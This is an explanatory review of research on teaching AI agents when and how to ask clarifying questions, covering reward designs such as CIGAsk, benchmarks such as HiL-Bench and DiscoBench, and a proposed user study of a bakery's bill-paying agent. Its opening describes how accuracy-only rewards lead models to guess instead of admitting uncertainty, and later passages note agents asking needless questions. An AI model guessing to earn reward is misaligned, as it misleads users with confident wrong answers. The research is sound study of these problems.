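Developers often improve a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that tests of accuracy reward unwarranted guessing in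 this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and finds that only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is minimal.

Changing how a model is rewarded in training can change how often it declines to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model trained with this reward declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in one test and 27.5% in another.

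An agent that asks a question, unlike one that declines to answer, can use the reply to reach a correct answer and earn the reward for it. Scoring the finished work therefore partly rewards good questions, but only if the practice task omits information the agent needs and someone is there to supply it. Even then, the score doesn't show which question helped, and it doesn't penalize useless ones.

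Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They trained a model to find the faulty parts of a program from vague requests, and let it question a simulated user. Rewarding success alone raised the task score from 38.6 to 56.8 out of 100, but the share of sessions that were easy on the user fell slightly, from 43.7% to 42.5%. On a second set of tasks, that share rose by two percentage points. These results suggest that ordinary training hardly improves an agent's ability to ask, but they are only weak evidence that it damages that ability.

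When the researchers left out only the reward for sparing the user effort, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or had to research. So the same kind of training can teach an agent to ask too much of the user if the reward doesn't account for the user's effort.

### Scoring a question by its reply

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a training method with separate rewards for what to ask and when. In one example, a user asks about a company's tax losses without specifying the year, and the accounts cover both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no new information and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got the figure right.

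To score a question, CIGAsk compares two versions of the conversation, one with the user's reply and one without:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

The probabilities come from a copy of the model that doesn't change during training. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. CIGAsk limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplies it by 0.3, so the reward for this question is 0.33.

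This score has no effect if the model never asks anything. CIGAsk therefore adds a bonus or penalty at the end of each attempt:

| | Model asks at least once | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The total is

reward = answer score + 0.3 × gain for each question + bonus or penalty

where the answer score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one. Both parts are necessary. The bonus alone would pay as much for "Could you say more?" as for "Which year?"

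The table shows what happened on 1,952 financial questions when the researchers removed each part from the training of a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Answer and gain | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

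The last row is the clearest evidence that a model rewarded only for its answers can learn to guess instead of asking. That model could question a cooperative user, but it asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous requests.

Despite the rates in the first row, most of the requests the fully trained model asked about would already be clear. About 16% of the requests in this collection are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. The same training worked much better on another model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones.

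Before the reinforcement learning, the model practised on about 1,300 sample conversations that contained clarifying questions, but after that practice alone it never asked any. Imitating examples worked far better in *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), where a model had to work out which object a description referred to. It learned to ask about every ambiguous description and no clear ones. But in that task a program could count the objects that fitted the description and show the model exactly when to stop asking, and no such program exists for a bakery's unstated wishes.

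CIGAsk also requires the correct answer to each practice question and a label for whether the request is ambiguous. A developer could write these for invented bakeries, but would then be deciding which of the owner's omissions make a request ambiguous.

### A method without ambiguity labels

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small separate model, the clarifier, to watch an agent at work. After each of the agent's actions, it either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward is

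R = [log P(goal | history, question, reply) − log P(goal | history)] ÷ length of the goal

where "goal" is a written statement of what the user really wants. Silence earns exactly 0. A question that only adds clutter can make the goal look less likely and earn a negative score, so the method needs no labels to discourage needless questions.

Unlike CIGAsk, this method takes its probabilities from the model being trained. When Li and colleagues tried doing the same with CIGAsk, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous requests. Deng and colleagues saw their reward rise steadily, so whether this choice causes problems may depend on the task or the rest of the training.

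Their clarifier had 1.7 billion parameters and learned from simulated shop customers. Across five agents, it raised average success on shop and airline tasks from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 clarification turns per task. A model more than four times its size, without this training, averaged 23.0% with 2.6 turns. Most of the improvement came from only 50 airline tasks, so the evidence for it is limited. There was also little room to improve, because one of the agents succeeded only 18% of the time even when it had the user's full wishes from the start.

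In the same study, rewarding the agent for questions that a model judged to look good worked as well on shop tasks but lowered success on airline tasks from 14.3% to 8.0%. A question can look good without getting useful information from the user.

Both methods reward information that helps finish the task. Like the priority formula in LHAW, they would therefore give almost no weight to the bakery owner's answer about her staff's sick notes. A developer could add her limits to the written goal, but would first have to work out which ones matter, which is the difficult part. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) comes a little closer by training agents to ask about needs the user never mentioned. Success on 25 shop tasks rose from 13% to 34% with one set of instructions and from 12% to 32% with another. But the unmentioned needs were still needs of the task, and the customers were simulated.

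### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh and colleagues used HiL-Bench to show how much agents learn by exploring a database. The test has 300 database and coding tasks, each with three to five gaps that stop an agent from finishing correctly. An agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies a missing fact only if the question is specifically about it.

To discourage both silence and endless questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps it asks about:

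Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent finds four of them with 50 questions. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. These are the results for six of the ten models:

| Model | Tasks completed in at least one of three tries | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
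| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |

The four models tested with all the information from the start completed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the coding tasks. Scores drop so steeply when agents start without that information partly because the researchers kept only tasks that an agent could almost never complete by guessing. Developers have since released stronger models, but GPT-6.1 Sol still missed nearly half of the important facts in Ask2Decide.

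Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, to ask better questions. Each question about a real gap added 0.3 to the model's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. Although it wasn't rewarded for finishing the task, both Ask-F1 and task completion improved on tasks not used in training. A model trained only on databases also improved at coding, and one trained only on coding improved at databases, though by less. Each comparison used only 30 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

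The reward encourages an agent to ask a lot of questions. In a task with four gaps, finding one adds 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a new gap is above about 15%. A bakery owner wouldn't put up with five pointless questions for every useful one, so a developer would have to raise the penalty. Sun and colleagues base their penalty on the user's effort, subtracting 0.1 for a question she can't answer and 0.5 for one that makes her look something up.

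### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An agent can fail to notice that information is missing, to ask a useful question, or to act on the reply. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these three skills separately on 500 software bug reports, using both the original reports and versions with most of the detail removed.

To test whether agents notice missing information, researchers gave them either complete or incomplete reports and varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. Claude Sonnet 4 did best. With strong encouragement, it asked no questions on 18% of the incomplete reports and asked needless ones on 3% of the complete reports. With a neutral instruction, it asked no questions on 44% of the incomplete reports. Llama 3.1 asked questions on more than 90% of both kinds when strongly encouraged, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instructions.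 So, depending on the model, an instruction to "ask if anything is unclear" may have no effect or may produce questions about nearly every task.

The researchers then required the models to ask questions. Qwen 3 Coder asked six on average and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four, mostly because Claude looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that the user was unlikely to know.

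Using the reply was a separate problem. Qwen 3 Coder would ask which files needed changing, then search for them anyway after being told. It solved 40.2% of the faults when it had this information and 47.6% when it didn't. The lower rate may be because it asked about harder faults, but the repeated searches show that it wasn't using the answers. An agent at the bakery would make the same mistake if it asked the owner which account belongs to the mill and then took the number from the latest invoice. These models are now old, so the three steps are more useful than the scores.

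*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in newer models. Its test, DiscoBench, has 211 research questions, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points that can send a web search the wrong way. Qwen3.6-Max rarely noticed these points and asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 89.5% of the questions it did ask got it past the ambiguity. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, but only 60.7% of its questions got it past the ambiguity.

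When the instructions warned of possible ambiguity, Qwen asked six times as often and 85.1% of its questions still worked, which suggests that its earlier success didn't come from asking only in the easiest cases. For a model like this, getting better at detecting ambiguity would help more than wording questions better. But averaged over ten models, the warning raised correct final answers only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

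Agents that didn't ask often kept searching. On the same set of ambiguous points, agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked, 56.5% when they guessed straight away, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly before guessing. The 93.4% is partly a result of the test's design, since the simulated user always had a clue that resolved the ambiguity. Agents may also have searched longest on the hardest points. Even so, if the bakery's agent finds two accounts for the mill, reading another hundred emails may only make it more confident in the wrong one.

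### What these tests leave out

In each of these tests, the missing information has a correct answer that the simulated user can supply. HiL-Bench rejects any gap without a single objective answer, and DiscoBench leaves out differences of preference. This makes scoring reliable, but the tests don't cover an owner who has no view yet on a 4% rise in the price of butter.

Real users also misunderstand questions, and CIGAsk's results suggest that training with such users could teach an agent to stop asking, when it should learn to ask more plainly. When the researchers used a weaker model as the simulated user, its answer fitted the user's real intention in only one of the eight cases they checked. The agent trained with it asked questions on 46.2% of ambiguous requests instead of 87.3%, because sensible questions earned little reward when the replies were wrong.

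A different problem arises when a user changes her mind, because these rewards compare every reply with a fixed goal. If the owner first wants automatic payments and then decides against them after hearing about forged invoices, the conversation has gone well, but the reward would count her new answer as an error.

The tests also don't detect when users agree too readily. If the agent asks "Shall I read all your email so I don't miss anything?" and the user says yes, a test based on finished invoices records a success. Because these scores depend on the finished work, choices about access and failure handling barely affect them.

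The study by Sun and colleagues included 33 real people with programming experience. They rated the trained agent 3.75 out of 5 overall and the original model 3.45, and in 79% of cases they considered the number of questions about right. But the trained agent asked them more high-effort questions than the other agents did, though it had almost never asked such questions in simulation. Ask2Decide found a similar mismatch between real and simulated replies.

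### A test with real beginners

A better test would be to have inexperienced people set up the bakery's agent and then observe what it does. Participants should be people who handle bills at work but have never configured an agent. They would get a realistic copy of the bakery's mailbox and accounts, and half an hour to learn about the suppliers. They should use their own judgement about privacy and risk, because if they followed a card listing the "right" preferences, they would only be simulating users.

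The researchers would assign each person at random to one of three set-ups: the product's defaults, an agent free to ask whatever it likes, or a helper with a checklist, a few carefully worded questions and narrow defaults. The agent would then work through a simulated month in about an hour, contacting the participant whenever its rules required it. Every group would face the same planted events:

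| Planted event | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A forged email gives a new account for the mill | Whether "never pay anyone new" covers account numbers as well as names |
| The bank's website freezes during a payment | Whether the agent checks before paying again |
| A sick note arrives from an employee | Whether the agent can open it |
| A new supplier sends its first bill | What narrow access costs the owner |
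| A doubtful bill falls due while she is unavailable | What the agent does without a reply |
| Her bookkeeper leaves halfway through the month | Whether she can find and change the rule that relies on him |

One question during set-up should also request access that the job doesn't need. The share of participants who say yes would measure how readily they agree. Before the month begins, the researchers could check each participant's understanding by asking what the agent will do in three specific cases. A wrong prediction would show a misunderstanding even if nothing went wrong later.

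The researchers would judge the agent by its harmful actions, the necessary work it left undone and the private messages it opened. They need to count unfinished work because an agent that did nothing would otherwise get a perfect score. They should also decide in advance that some actions, such as opening the sick note, count as harmful even if the owner approved them.

Burden would include the minutes people spend on set-up and on later requests, and the number of questions they couldn't answer. A helper that asks six questions on the first day may avoid sixty more later in the month, so counting only set-up would penalise it unfairly.

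To measure regret, the researchers would show participants a plain list of the agent's actions, taken from the software's records, and ask which ones they would have stopped or wanted to see first. Participants should answer before learning how the actions turned out, since almost anyone would regret paying an invoice after hearing it was forged. The list should include actions that went well. Asking people only whether they felt in control would not be enough, as Yan's study showed.

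If 40% of one group let the forged payment through, the researchers would need about 80 people in each of the three groups, or 240 in all, to detect a fall to 20% in another. Participants could start with a bonus that shrinks with each bad payment and each late fee, to give them a reason to be careful. The bonus still wouldn't be their own money, though, and people in a study expect something to happen. A smaller follow-up could let real owners use the best set-up with their own mailboxes for a month, with sending, deleting and paying switched off.
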